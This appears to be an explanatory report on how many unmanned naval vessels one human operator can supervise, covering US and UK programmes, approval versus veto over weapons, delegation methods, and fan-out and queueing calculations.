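# Human supervision of many unmanned vessels in naval combat: workload, sensor fusion and the limits of remote control

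## Control ships and the unmanned vessels around them

An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that sails without a crew aboard. People steer some USVs remotely, software steers others, and many use both. An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) is the submerged equivalent. The US Navy has experimented with unmanned craft for decades but started acquiring small USVs by the hundred only in 2025. It and Britain's Royal Navy now plan to operate unmanned vessels with their crewed warships. An operator monitors and directs one or more of these vessels from a console on a crewed warship or from a centre ashore. A warship with such operators aboard is a control ship.

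USVs can form a screen, a group of vessels spread around a more valuable ship to detect and stop attackers, which gives the ship's crew earlier warning. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a boat two metres high at about 13 nautical miles (24 kilometres). Farther off, the curve of the Earth hides the boat. An attacker making 35 knots (nautical miles per hour) covers that distance in 22 minutes. A USV stationed 10 nautical miles out on the attacker's side, with its radar only four metres above the water, can detect the same boat 17 or 18 nautical miles from the ship, which gives the crew half an hour of warning.

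A commander can also more freely risk a vessel with nobody aboard. Rebecca Gassler, then in charge of buying robotic systems for the US Navy, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, then director of surface warfare on its staff, made this case to a Senate subcommittee in April 2026. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), they compared unmanned systems with the Scouting Force, the cruisers and destroyers that did the US fleet's large-scale reconnaissance before and during the Second World War. They listed scouting, screening, harassment and attrition as jobs for the new craft.

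### What the vessels carry and who sits at the consoles

The smallest craft in these plans are speedboats. The 24-foot Corsair, from the Texas company Saronic, reaches about 35 knots, can travel more than 1,000 nautical miles and carries up to 1,000 pounds of sensors or explosives, according to The Aviationist (2026). Medium vessels are closer to small ships. Seahawk and its older sister ship, Sea Hunter, are nearly 135 feet long, according to C4ISRNET's *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*. They send data to crewed ships that hunt submarines. Saronic's newer Marauder is longer, at 180 feet (Schuler, 2026, *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*).

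Gassler and Trinque want medium vessels to carry sensors, radio relays, supplies and weapons that fit into standard shipping containers, so that a crew in port could swap them quickly and change a vessel's job between voyages. An operator would then have to know what each vessel is carrying as well as where it is.

UUVs do underwater work such as clearing mines. Hung Cao, the acting Navy Secretary, said in October 2026 that the Navy had used them for this in the area of the Strait of Hormuz (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an operator has much less contact with a submerged vehicle than with a boat.

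The US Navy has created a new job, the robotics warfare specialist. These specialists run and maintain the vessels and are supposed to be the experts on navigation software, data systems and machine learning, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. One of the new units, Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32, took small boats to a NATO exercise in the Baltic in June 2026 and played the attacker. Its commander, Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein, said the defending crews found it hard first to spot the USV and then to tell whether it was coming at them (Keenan, 2026, *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026*).

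A contact is something a sensor has detected but nobody has yet identified. A track is a running estimate of one object's position and motion, which software or a person builds from successive detections. Suppose a scout boat's radar detects an object 16 nautical miles from the control ship at 14:00 and again at 14.5 miles at 14:03. The object has closed 1.5 miles in three minutes, which is 30 knots, and if it holds its course and speed it will reach the ship in another 29 minutes. The operator now has a track but still does not know whether the object is a smuggler, a coastguard launch or an explosive boat. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target or group of targets, and it should come only after somebody has identified the target.

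A hypothetical formation of one control ship, three operators and 20 USVs illustrates the workload. A real force of this kind would also include UUVs, but leaving them out simplifies the arithmetic.

| Vessels | Number | Equipment | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout boats, about 7 metres long | 12 | Radar and cameras | Find and inspect surface contacts from a ring 10 nautical miles around the ship |
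| Sonar vessels, about 40 metres long | 4 | Sonar, which finds submerged objects by sound | Search for submarines |
| Missile vessels, about 55 metres long | 4 | Missiles in containers | Stay near the ship and fire when someone aboard it orders an engagement |

Two of the operators have seven vessels each and the third has six. In a quiet hour, the software steers. Each vessel sends its position, fuel state, engine condition and whatever its sensors have picked up. The operators send back waypoints, areas to avoid and requests to investigate something. If each vessel reports one contact in that hour that its software cannot identify, an operator has about seven to sort out, or roughly one every nine minutes. Most will be fishing boats. The operator points a camera at the contact, compares its position with those broadcast by merchant ships, labels it and goes back to watching.

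In an attack, the same 20 vessels might each send a contact within two minutes, which leaves an operator 18 seconds for each. Some of the contacts will be duplicates, because the scouts sit about five miles apart and can each detect a small boat at about seven and a half miles, so one attacker can show up on two or three radars. Meanwhile, the operators have to move vessels out of danger, fill the gap if a scout stops transmitting, and pass tracks to the officers who control the ship's weapons. One of those officers may have to approve each shot, or may only be able to stop shots that software has begun.

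### Fleets and orders at the end of 2026

The US Navy began 2025 with four small USVs and ended it with close to 400, Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander told a symposium in January 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*). He forecast nearly 500 small and about 11 medium vessels, and expected unmanned systems to make up about 45% of the surface force by 2045. These figures don't measure how many boats have a trained operator, a working link and a place in a battle plan. The units that would supply the operators are very new. The Navy was setting up three USV divisions in January 2026, according to Military Times' *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026).

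Medium vessels are further behind. In September 2026 the Navy ordered 30 of them, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million each. The first should arrive before the end of September 2027. According to Harper (2026), in *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M*, the Navy checked at sea before signing that each vessel could perceive its surroundings, follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and complete a long mission. These are all abilities of a single vessel, and a vessel could pass all three tests and still take up most of an operator's attention in a fight.

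Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the Navy's surface development group, expects up to 30 medium USVs and thousands of small ones in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment*. At the imaginary formation's ratio of three operators to 20 vessels, 2,000 boats at sea would need 300 people at consoles at any moment, or 900 people working eight-hour watches to cover a full day. If each person could handle twice as many boats, the Navy would need half as many operators and save a great deal of money.

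The dates may be unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that the Navy had had "limited success" in turning its unmanned research into procurement programmes. It blamed turnover among senior leaders and an organisation that funds ships, submarines and aircraft separately. But GAO finished the audit in March 2025, before the Navy put its robotic purchases under a single executive and before most of the small boats arrived.

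On 8 October 2026 the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt left San Diego with a medium USV among its escorts. It was the first time a deployed carrier group had taken along a USV too large to stow aboard a ship. The Navy would not tell reporters which vessel it was. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) suggested it was Seahawk, which had practised refuelling with a Navy destroyer in September. Seahawk's maker, Leidos, has since identified it as the vessel in ON&T's *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*. Leidos says the vessel can follow waypoints without GPS, steer around closed areas and switch to another communications path when one fails, and that a person can take over by remote control.

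Cao said of the deployment, "Imagine having more guns out there." Seahawk had no guns when Leidos delivered it in 2021. It carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, and the Navy has not said what it carries now. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, expected it to serve as a distant sensor platform. He also said in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* that Seahawk is slower than the carrier, so the group needs tactics to avoid leaving it behind.

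The US Navy's future control ships are mostly still plans. In December 2025 the Navy announced a small frigate, the FF(X), based on a Coast Guard cutter. NAVSEA's *Navy Announces New Small Surface Combatant* (2025) lists surface warfare as the ship's main mission, says it will be able to "command unmanned systems", and gives 2028 as the launch date for the first hull. Gassler and Trinque pair the frigate with medium USVs, which would take more of the risk while the frigate took the missions that need people aboard. They also told the senators that "manned platforms will assure command and control" of unmanned systems in the hardest combat conditions. They did not say how many vessels each ship would control, how many operators this would require, or how a ship under attack would keep its links working.

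Britain has a similar plan with later dates. The Royal Navy wants at least six Common Combat Vessels to replace its six Type 45 air defence destroyers from the early 2030s. Each would be a "control hub" for uncrewed systems, in the words of the UK government's *At least six new air defence warships to defend UK waters*, a press release of June 2026 from the Starmer government, which has since left office. The release names four kinds of uncrewed platform that would serve beside the new ships:

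- Type 91, which carries missiles
- Type 92, which senses under water
- Type 93, an extra-large UUV
- Type 94, which carries sensors

With sensors and missiles spread over separate hulls, an enemy cannot disable all of them with one hit, but air defence, the fastest kind of naval fighting, would depend on links between the hulls. The money announced in June pays for the start of design work, so nobody can yet test the idea with the real ships.

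### Patrols, a strike and a sinking

In March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that it was using uncrewed speedboats for patrols in its campaign against Iran (Jeans 2026, *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, Reuters). The boats were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs) from the Maryland company BlackSea, and by then they had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles, according to GDN Online's *America deploys uncrewed drone boats for patrols*. That is an average of about five knots, a loitering pace. The figures show that the boats can keep going in a war zone, but not how many people watched them or how often someone had to step in.

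In June a Corsair picked up the two-man crew of an Army Apache helicopter that had come down off Oman. The BBC's *What we know about US sea drone used in helicopter crew rescue* reports that Clark, an outside expert, thought a person with a joystick had probably steered the boat to the men. That guess is plausible. A boat that can navigate by itself may still need one person's full attention at critical moments.

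On 12 July, three Corsair sea drones carrying explosives entered the port at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz, and hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, described this in *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) as the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat operations. The attack was part of a larger wave of strikes by aircraft, ships and aerial drones that night. CENTCOM's video, filmed from an aircraft overhead and a camera on one of the boats, shows the three approaching separately and a small submarine on the dock ahead. The video ends at the explosions, so it does not show how much damage they did.

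Only some details of who controlled the boats are public. A CENTCOM spokesman told Altman (2026), in *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time*, that Task Force 59, the Navy's testing unit for unmanned systems in Bahrain, had brought Corsairs into the region in late March. But The Aviationist noted that a defence official had told USNI News that CENTCOM ran the strike directly, without the task force or the Navy. CENTCOM's announcement omits where the operators sat, how many there were and how much of the steering the software did, so there may have been one operator per boat or one for all three. The target also made supervision easier in one respect, because a building ashore does not move. Although the strike is good evidence that small USVs can get into a defended harbour, it offers little evidence about supervising a screen of unmanned vessels, where the contacts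 move and most of them are innocent.

The littoral combat ship Cooperstown, a small warship with a light crew, launched four aerial drones and one USV against the former USS Simpson, a retired frigate, in the Atlantic. The drones made three strikes as part of a wider live-fire attack that sank the frigate. Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* dates the event to about 28 September and calls the exercise UNITAS 2026, but that label looks like a mistake, and the sinking almost certainly took place in 2025. The article appeared in May 2026 and describes something that happened "last fall", and a Navy photo caption in SOFX's *U.S. Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats for Patrols in Iran Conflict, Pentagon Confirms* (2026) places a GARC in the Atlantic during UNITAS 2025.

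Cooperstown launched five unmanned craft, but most of the control was elsewhere. A Fourth Fleet spokesperson told Defense One that officers had commanded the exercise mainly from a Maritime Operations Center ashore, with some senior staff afloat. The Robotics Operations Coordinator, who monitored the status of each unmanned system, was also ashore, and the ship had no robotics specialist aboard. The spokesperson did not give a total number of operators. Only one of the five craft was a surface vessel, and their target could neither move nor shoot. The imaginary formation has 20 USVs and faces enemies that can move and shoot.

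### Control from the ship or from the shore

A control centre ashore has room for more people than a warship, takes up none of the ship's bunks or consoles, and keeps its staff out of danger if a missile hits the formation. The same team can also keep controlling a group of vessels while the crewed ships come and go. But every order and camera picture has to cross a long-distance link, which an enemy will try to cut.

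Staff ashore also know less about what is happening around the ship. During the Simpson exercise, drone flights had to compete with the ship's manoeuvres, crewed aircraft and gunnery, and for space on the flight deck. The commander paused most of the flights for a few days while engineers looked into suspected radio interference. People aboard usually notice such conflicts first. The Fourth Fleet seems to have recognised this, since its spokesperson suggested a dedicated robotics officer or liaison for future deployments and promised fuller briefings with the ship's own operations staff.

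Putting the operators on a ship shortens the link and seats them near the captain, but it takes up space on board and exposes them to attack. The U.S. Navy has built one dedicated control room for unmanned craft on a warship, the carrier George H.W. Bush, where pilots will fly the MQ-25, an unmanned aircraft. Installing it took several years, even on one of the largest warships in the world. The FF(X) will have far less room, and if the enemy sinks or cripples it, the unmanned vessels lose their operators. Any force that relies on control ships therefore needs a second crew elsewhere that can take over the vessels, or software that can direct them without an operator.

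There is little public evidence of how unmanned surface vessels are controlled from ships at sea. According to the caption of an April 2026 Navy photograph, *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026), one robotics warfare specialist operated Seahawk through a "local teleoperated control system" while the group trained. The example involves only one operator and one vessel, at close range. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, expected the deployment to answer more basic questions, such as how reliably the group can communicate with Seahawk and whether the vessel should stay close to the carrier or operate over the horizon.

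Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's most senior officer, said in February 2026 that he was not ready to publish an unmanned strategy because he was still working out the command structure, Breaking Defense reported. A draft defence bill from members of the House Armed Services Committee would require the Navy to confirm to Congress, before accepting a USV, that it has worked out how it will operate the vessel.

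## Remote control, supervision and autonomy

People run crewless vessels in three ways. Under direct remote control, an operator works the throttle and rudder from a console, watching a camera feed and correcting continuously. Under supervisory control, software does the continuous steering while the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes. In autonomous operation, software carries out a task within limits that people set beforehand, without further instructions. An operator using direct remote control can handle only one boat at a time, so a ratio such as seven boats to one person is possible only when software does the steering.

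### Different modes on the same vessel

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed experiments in which one person controlled several unmanned vehicles, mostly aircraft, and divided the work into nested loops. The innermost loop is motion control, which for a boat means holding a course and speed. The next is navigation, which covers routes, timing and areas to avoid. The outermost is the mission, which involves deciding what to look at and how to respond. Checks on engines and fuel run alongside these loops and tend to get whatever attention is left. An operator who is steering a boat by hand to keep it off the rocks has little attention left for identifying a contact, but can't neglect the steering because hitting the rocks would end the boat's mission.

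Each loop can have a different amount of automation. The highest number of vehicles in the review was 12, in a simulation of Tomahawk cruise missiles. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, but the reviewers estimated that the operator still approved mission decisions. Missiles are also an easier case than boats, because they make one short trip and leave little time for anyone to intervene.

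One of the missile vessels in the imaginary formation might run like this:

| Function | How it runs | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and avoiding collisions | Autonomous, inside an area the operator has drawn | The vessel carries on and turns away from traffic |
| Radar search | Supervisory control: software builds tracks and the operator corrects them | Tracks keep appearing, including any wrong ones |
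| Camera | Direct remote control | The camera keeps pointing where the operator left it |
| Missiles | Software proposes an engagement and an officer must approve it | Nothing fires |

In 2021 the US Navy test-fired an SM-6 missile from the USV Ranger, a vessel that can steer itself and was operating with the same Leidos software that now runs Seahawk, according to Seapower (2026). Software that navigates a ship does not have to control its launcher.

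Civil regulators also consider a ship's functions separately. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026. The US Coast Guard says it covers autonomous or remote operation of "key functions and systems". The master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The code exempts warships, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. Navies have no agreed vocabulary of their own, so a navy that calls a boat autonomous may mean only that it can steer itself. The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) says the lack of precise, uniform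 terms made operations less safe.

### Approval and veto

A person is in the loop if an action needs that person's approval, on the loop if the person can stop the action, and out of the loop if the person takes no part once the task is set. Approval and veto differ most when the person does not respond, because the action then goes ahead if the person had only a veto but not if it needed approval.

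Suppose a trawler crosses the bow of the missile vessel in the table at about the same time as a scout boat's radar detects a fast boat heading for the control ship, and the software proposes a missile shot. The vessel turns to starboard without waiting for approval. The operator can see the turn on the display and cancel it, so the operator is on the loop for steering. An officer must approve the shot, so the officer is in the loop for firing. If both people are busy for the next 30 seconds, the vessel still avoids the trawler but does not fire the missile.

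If the radio link fails, the vessel still avoids the trawler, but the operator can no longer cancel the turn. The operator is now out of the loop for steering, although nobody chose that. The missile cannot fire, because no approval can reach the vessel. If the officer had only a veto, the vessel could fire without the officer being able to stop it, unless its designers had programmed it to hold fire when it loses contact.

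Functions in different modes can also interfere with each other. For example, the turn away from the trawler may swing the camera off the fast boat just as the officer is trying to identify it.

A veto is more useful when the action is easy to undo. If an operator cancels a turn five seconds late, a vessel moving at 30 knots has travelled about 77 metres in the wrong direction. A missile may be impossible to recall five seconds after launch. But people use "on the loop" both for a veto before an action starts and for a chance to interrupt it once it has started.

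Requiring an officer to approve each shot is slower than giving the officer a veto. If software proposes three engagements at once and the officer needs ten seconds to check each, shots that require approval can be fired at 10, 20 and 30 seconds. With a 15-second veto window, the officer will have checked one proposal and half of another when time runs out, so two missiles will launch without a full check.

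During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decisions. They had little training, and their displays were confusing and often wrong. Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people, as Cummings, Bruni and colleagues recount. The experiments in their review do not settle whether it is better in general for operators to approve each action or only to have a veto. People controlling up to four simulated aircraft performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve each action. In other experiments, requiring approval failed as the workload rose, and a veto worked better for scheduling tasks.

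In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch institute TNO designed ways for one person to supervise several naval USVs. They showed two experts in naval operations one design in which software proposed tasks and another in which it pursued goals by itself. Neither design was better in every situation, so the team combined them and consulted two more experts. In the combined version, software carries out routine manoeuvres automatically but waits for a person before taking actions that could endanger people or escalate a conflict.

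Under the team's "human-approved execution", a task can go ahead when a human approves it, but also on "the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval". The human therefore has a veto, because the task proceeds if they don't respond. The designers can lock a critical task into this setting for the whole mission, but the timer still applies. A navy that buys such a system should check what it does when the timer expires. The design is still a concept, and four experts are a very small sample, though their preference for mixed modes is sensible.

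### How operators hand over work

The most detailed way to delegate is to give a vessel a list of waypoints, the positions it should pass through. This relieves the operator of steering but of little else. If each of the 20 vessels in the formation needs a new waypoint every ten minutes, each of the three operators has to send one every 90 seconds. The chart shows where each vessel should be but may not show why one is late, so a boat that has dodged a fishing fleet can look the same as one with a failing engine.

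An operator can instead draw an area and leave the software to plan the search inside it. One order per vessel per hour might then be enough, or about seven an hour for each operator. However, the operator no longer sees the sequence in which the vessel searches or the corners it misses. A shaded box on the chart looks reassuring even if the vessel has spent half the hour going around traffic, so the display needs to show which water the sensors have covered.

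A person can still improve the results when software does the planning. *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a simulated team of vehicles that planned its own work while searching for, tracking and neutralising targets. People who guided the planner by setting its goals improved the team's performance by up to 50%, but they made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. For a naval screen, this would favour letting the operator choose which area matters most and leaving the exact tracks to the software.

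A play is a preset task for a group, named after the moves that a sports team rehearses. *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes control software based on plays, with a shared breakdown of each task so that a person can hand over the whole task or only some of its steps. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports an earlier test in which people played capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots. They could use plays, waypoints or both, and this flexibility improved performance.

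Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, applied the idea to 12 simulated air, land and sea vehicles defending a base. The operator chose a type of play and a place, and the software picked a vehicle and a route. One person managed all 12 vehicles effectively, but did not have to interpret the camera pictures, a job assigned to a separate sensor operator. A naval operator who also has to identify contacts would have more to do.

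An operator who calls a play can easily miss what a vessel has stopped doing to take part in it. If an "investigate" play pulls one scout out of the imaginary formation's ring, its neighbours are ten miles apart and their radars, which each reach seven and a half miles, still overlap well. If the software sends two neighbouring scouts, the gap grows to 14 miles and the radars barely overlap. The operator gave only one short order and may not notice the thin spot in the screen of scouts. Plays also suit the situations their designers imagined, and an operator in a hurry may call the closest match when none really fits.

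Software can also handle routine events and alert the operator only to exceptions, such as an unidentified contact or a vessel that has strayed from its route. This is management by exception, although Cummings, Bruni and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that offer a veto. Say each of the 20 vessels picks up ten contacts an hour and its software identifies nine. The operators then see 20 contacts an hour between them instead of 200. But if the software is wrong about 1% of the 180 it identified, nearly two mislabelled contacts an hour pass without an alert.

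People may work this way even without being asked. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional pilots supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings. With more than about ten drones, the pilots shifted from following the fleet to reacting to problems. They could take manual control of one drone at a time while the rest kept flying their routes, returned home or held position.

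Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the operator and the software during the mission. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that the level of automation can in principle change over time for any function. For example, once more than five contacts are waiting, software could start labelling the ones it can identify most reliably, then hand the task back when the queue is short. This helps the operator when the workload is highest, but an operator who returns to a contact marked "fishing boat" has to know whether a colleague or the software labelled it.

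van Tuijn and colleagues list this kind of mode confusion among the disadvantages of their own mixed design, and the European Defence Agency includes "control confusion" in its list of risks. One remedy is to let only the operator change the mode, which prevents surprises but adds a decision at the busiest moment. A cheaper one is to make the mode obvious. In FleetScape, a drone under manual control turns yellow on both the model of the site and the small map, and the status board labels it "Manual".

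### One operator for several vessels, as claimed and as shown

Several US Navy programmes have software meant to let one operator run many vessels, but the public evidence is mostly about how many vessels a system can connect. *Navy uses European exercise to help evaluate unmanned vessels* (Breaking Defense, 2025) quotes Rear Admiral Michael Mattis, commander of Task Force 66, which tests unmanned systems in Europe. In June 2025 he said the task force's record was "about 12 USVs" and one aerial drone at the same time from a "single pane of glass", meaning a single control station. He did not say how many people were working at it. The ratio would be about 13 to one with one operator, but only about three to one with four.

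In an April 2025 trial of another system, Vesuvius Spiral 2, US Sixth Fleet staff in Naples controlled USVs off Troia, Portugal, about 2,000 kilometres away. This is good evidence that the software can pass orders over a long distance. In *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center*, an article from the Navy centre that developed the system, Holloway (2025) writes that the trial also validated one operator's ability to manage several air, surface and underwater vehicles. The article gives no ratio of vehicles to operators and no figures for the operator's performance.

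The Navy has also run eight small USVs together using Leviathan, a package that combines navigation, target recognition and a common control system. Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* reports that the boats needed "minimal human input" and repeats the Navy's statement that a single operator can manage multiple vessels. It does not give the number of operators at the test or describe what the boats had to do. They might need far less help to cross an empty range in formation than to sort fishing boats from attackers. To judge the software, an outsider would need to know how many operators took part, how long the run lasted, how many contacts appeared and how often somebody had to step in.

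Leidos and Havoc are combining their software so that one operator can coordinate several craft even when communications are poor, starting with a USV called Sea Archer, according to NextGenDefense. The project is still in development and has not yet shown how many craft one operator can coordinate. Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* describes the commercial sector as just beginning to move from one operator per vessel to one operator for several.

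Software can coordinate far more vehicles than this in simulation. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report teams of 200 simulated aircraft coordinated by their company's system. People set the goals and limits, approve consequential actions and can override the software. If each aircraft needed one approval an hour, a lone supervisor would face one every 18 seconds on average.

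### A model of submarine crews and their vehicles

Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy submariners, modelled the benefit of having each crew run more UUVs from a future attack submarine that has only a few crews for them. In their model, a crew that must stay in the loop can run one vehicle, an arrangement they reserve for tasks such as using weapons. A crew on the loop can run three, for coordinated searches and tracking. A crew out of the loop can run 18, which could be used for jobs that involve no weapons and need no supervision, such as seafloor surveys.

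With four crews, the model gives these distances scanned in a day:

| UUVs on the submarine | Miles with one UUV per crew | Miles with three UUVs per crew |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 | 247 |
| 4 | 240 | 330 |
| 6 | 240 | 494 |
| 8 | 240 | 659 |

Simple arithmetic reproduces the results. Each of the four crews works half the day, so two are on duty at any time. Each crew on duty runs one vehicle, so 240 miles in 24 hours works out to five miles an hour per vehicle. More UUVs would not increase the distance covered, because no crew would be free to run them.

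If each crew runs three vehicles, the two crews on duty can run six. But the vehicles need time to recharge, and in the model none works more than about 69% of the time. On average, five and a half of the eight vehicles are therefore working, so the system is now limited by the number of vehicles rather than crews. They scan 659 miles, 2.75 times the original distance.

This is why the jump from three to 18 adds no distance. Eight UUVs still scan 659 miles, though two crews can now do the work of four. That matters on a submarine, where every extra person needs a bunk, food and air. By the same arithmetic, the total would be 480 miles if a crew could really handle only two vehicles, and would stay at 659 if it could handle five.

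All three ratios are assumed inputs to the model. The one-to-one figure comes from large armed drones, which each occupy a pilot continuously. Landreth and Pfau call the figure of three "a first approximation" and think the real number might be much higher. They got 18 by dividing a 72-hour mission by the four hours needed to launch and recover one vehicle, so it is a limit on traffic through the submarine's hatches and doesn't measure how many vehicles a person can track.

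The ratio could also change during a mission. Suppose a crew is supervising three UUVs on a search and one finds an enemy submarine. If using a weapon requires the crew's continuous attention to that vehicle, the other two would go unsupervised just as the search becomes dangerous.

Landreth and Pfau report that "utilization", the share of time that the vehicles are in use, rises from 0.25 to 0.69 when eight UUVs go from one per crew to three per crew. Operator utilisation, the share of time that an operator is busy with tasks that demand action, can move in the opposite direction. At one UUV per crew, the vehicles are idle three quarters of the time even though the crews on duty have no attention to spare. Landreth and Pfau assume in their model that a crew gets as much out of each of three vehicles as it did out of one.

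## Calculating how many vessels one operator can supervise

Landreth and Pfau had to assume how many UUVs a crew could run, but robotics researchers have tried to calculate such numbers from measurable times. Fan-out (FO) is the number of vehicles one operator can run at a required standard of performance, and it depends mainly on two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below the standard. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring its performance back up to standard, including the time to work out what is wrong.

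### From neglect time to fan-out

Suppose a scout boat searches well enough for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. In those nine minutes, the operator can deal with nine other boats for a minute each. With the original boat, that makes ten:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the formula this way. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) starts from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. Here one robot takes up one minute in ten, so ten robots would take up all of the operator's time.

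The "+ 1" is correct only if the boat keeps working while the operator deals with it. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* therefore divides activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. If the scout keeps searching during the minute the operator spends on it, its activity time is ten minutes and the fan-out is ten, but if it has to stop, its activity time is nine minutes and the fan-out is nine.

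Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first put a simulated robot in a maze and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. This overestimated neglect time, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and often did not trust it to get around small obstacles. A naval operator will probably not leave a boat alone for nine minutes near a tanker, even if its software could steer safely for that long.

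### Three answers for the same boats

Each boat takes up one minute of the operator's time in every ten, so utilisation is N/10 for N boats. A fan-out of ten therefore means 100% utilisation, which leaves no spare time and works only if two boats never need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping utilisation to 70% would limit the operator to seven boats.

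Cummings and Mitchell also changed the formula to include waiting time (WT), because a vehicle that needs help often doesn't get it immediately. The operator may be busy with another vehicle or may not have noticed the problem. If each one-minute interaction comes with two minutes of waiting, the fan-out drops to four:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4

| Calculation | Boats | Assumption |
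|---|---|---|
| Original fan-out | 10 | The boats never need help at the same time, and the operator never rests |
| 70% ceiling on utilisation | 7 | Spare time absorbs the irregular demand, and the operator notices problems quickly |
| Fan-out with waiting | 4 | Every minute a boat waits costs the operator a minute that could have gone to another boat |

The assumption behind the answer of four is reasonable when a boat is waiting because the operator is looking at the wrong part of the display. But if it is waiting because the operator is helping another boat, the formula counts the same minute twice, once as waiting and once as interaction. Waits also get shorter as boats are removed, so a two-minute wait measured with ten boats would probably be shorter with four. Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula to give an upper limit, not a prediction. Seven is the most useful of these figures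 for planning a quiet patrol, and the operators in the imaginary formation have six or seven vessels each.

All three calculations treat the boats as identical. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to the others. Suppose an operator has six of these scouts and a missile vessel that needs a minute's attention after four minutes of neglect. Attending to all six scouts takes six minutes, which is longer than the missile vessel can be left, so the group fails the test even though the operator would be busy only 80% of the time. The operator could still manage by returning to the missile vessel halfway through each round of scouts, but would have to remember to do it.

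### How much waiting there is in practice

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in a simulation in which 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. On average, queues caused 35 seconds of waiting, the operators' work on problems caused 82 seconds, and problems the operators had not noticed caused 264 seconds. The operators missed these problems because they had lost situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding it and anticipating what happens next.

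Including the waits cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The estimate fell least for software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods in advance and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The finding that most of the waiting came from unnoticed problems is more convincing, because it held in both the easy and the hard missions.

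Xu and colleagues used fan-out to choose the fleet sizes for their drone study. In early trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. In the main study, six pilots answered questions about the state of their drones, and their average score fell from 0.86 out of 1 with five drones to 0.63 with ten. Based on the timings from the early trials, ten drones would keep a pilot busy 94% of the time, and limiting that to 70% would allow only seven drones. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound and consider five to ten drones the practical range.

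### The operator as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long a contact waits for a decision, which a utilisation figure does not show. It treats contacts as customers and the operator as the clerk. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation for this kind of analysis, in which one operator supervises air, surface and underwater vehicles against several enemies at once.

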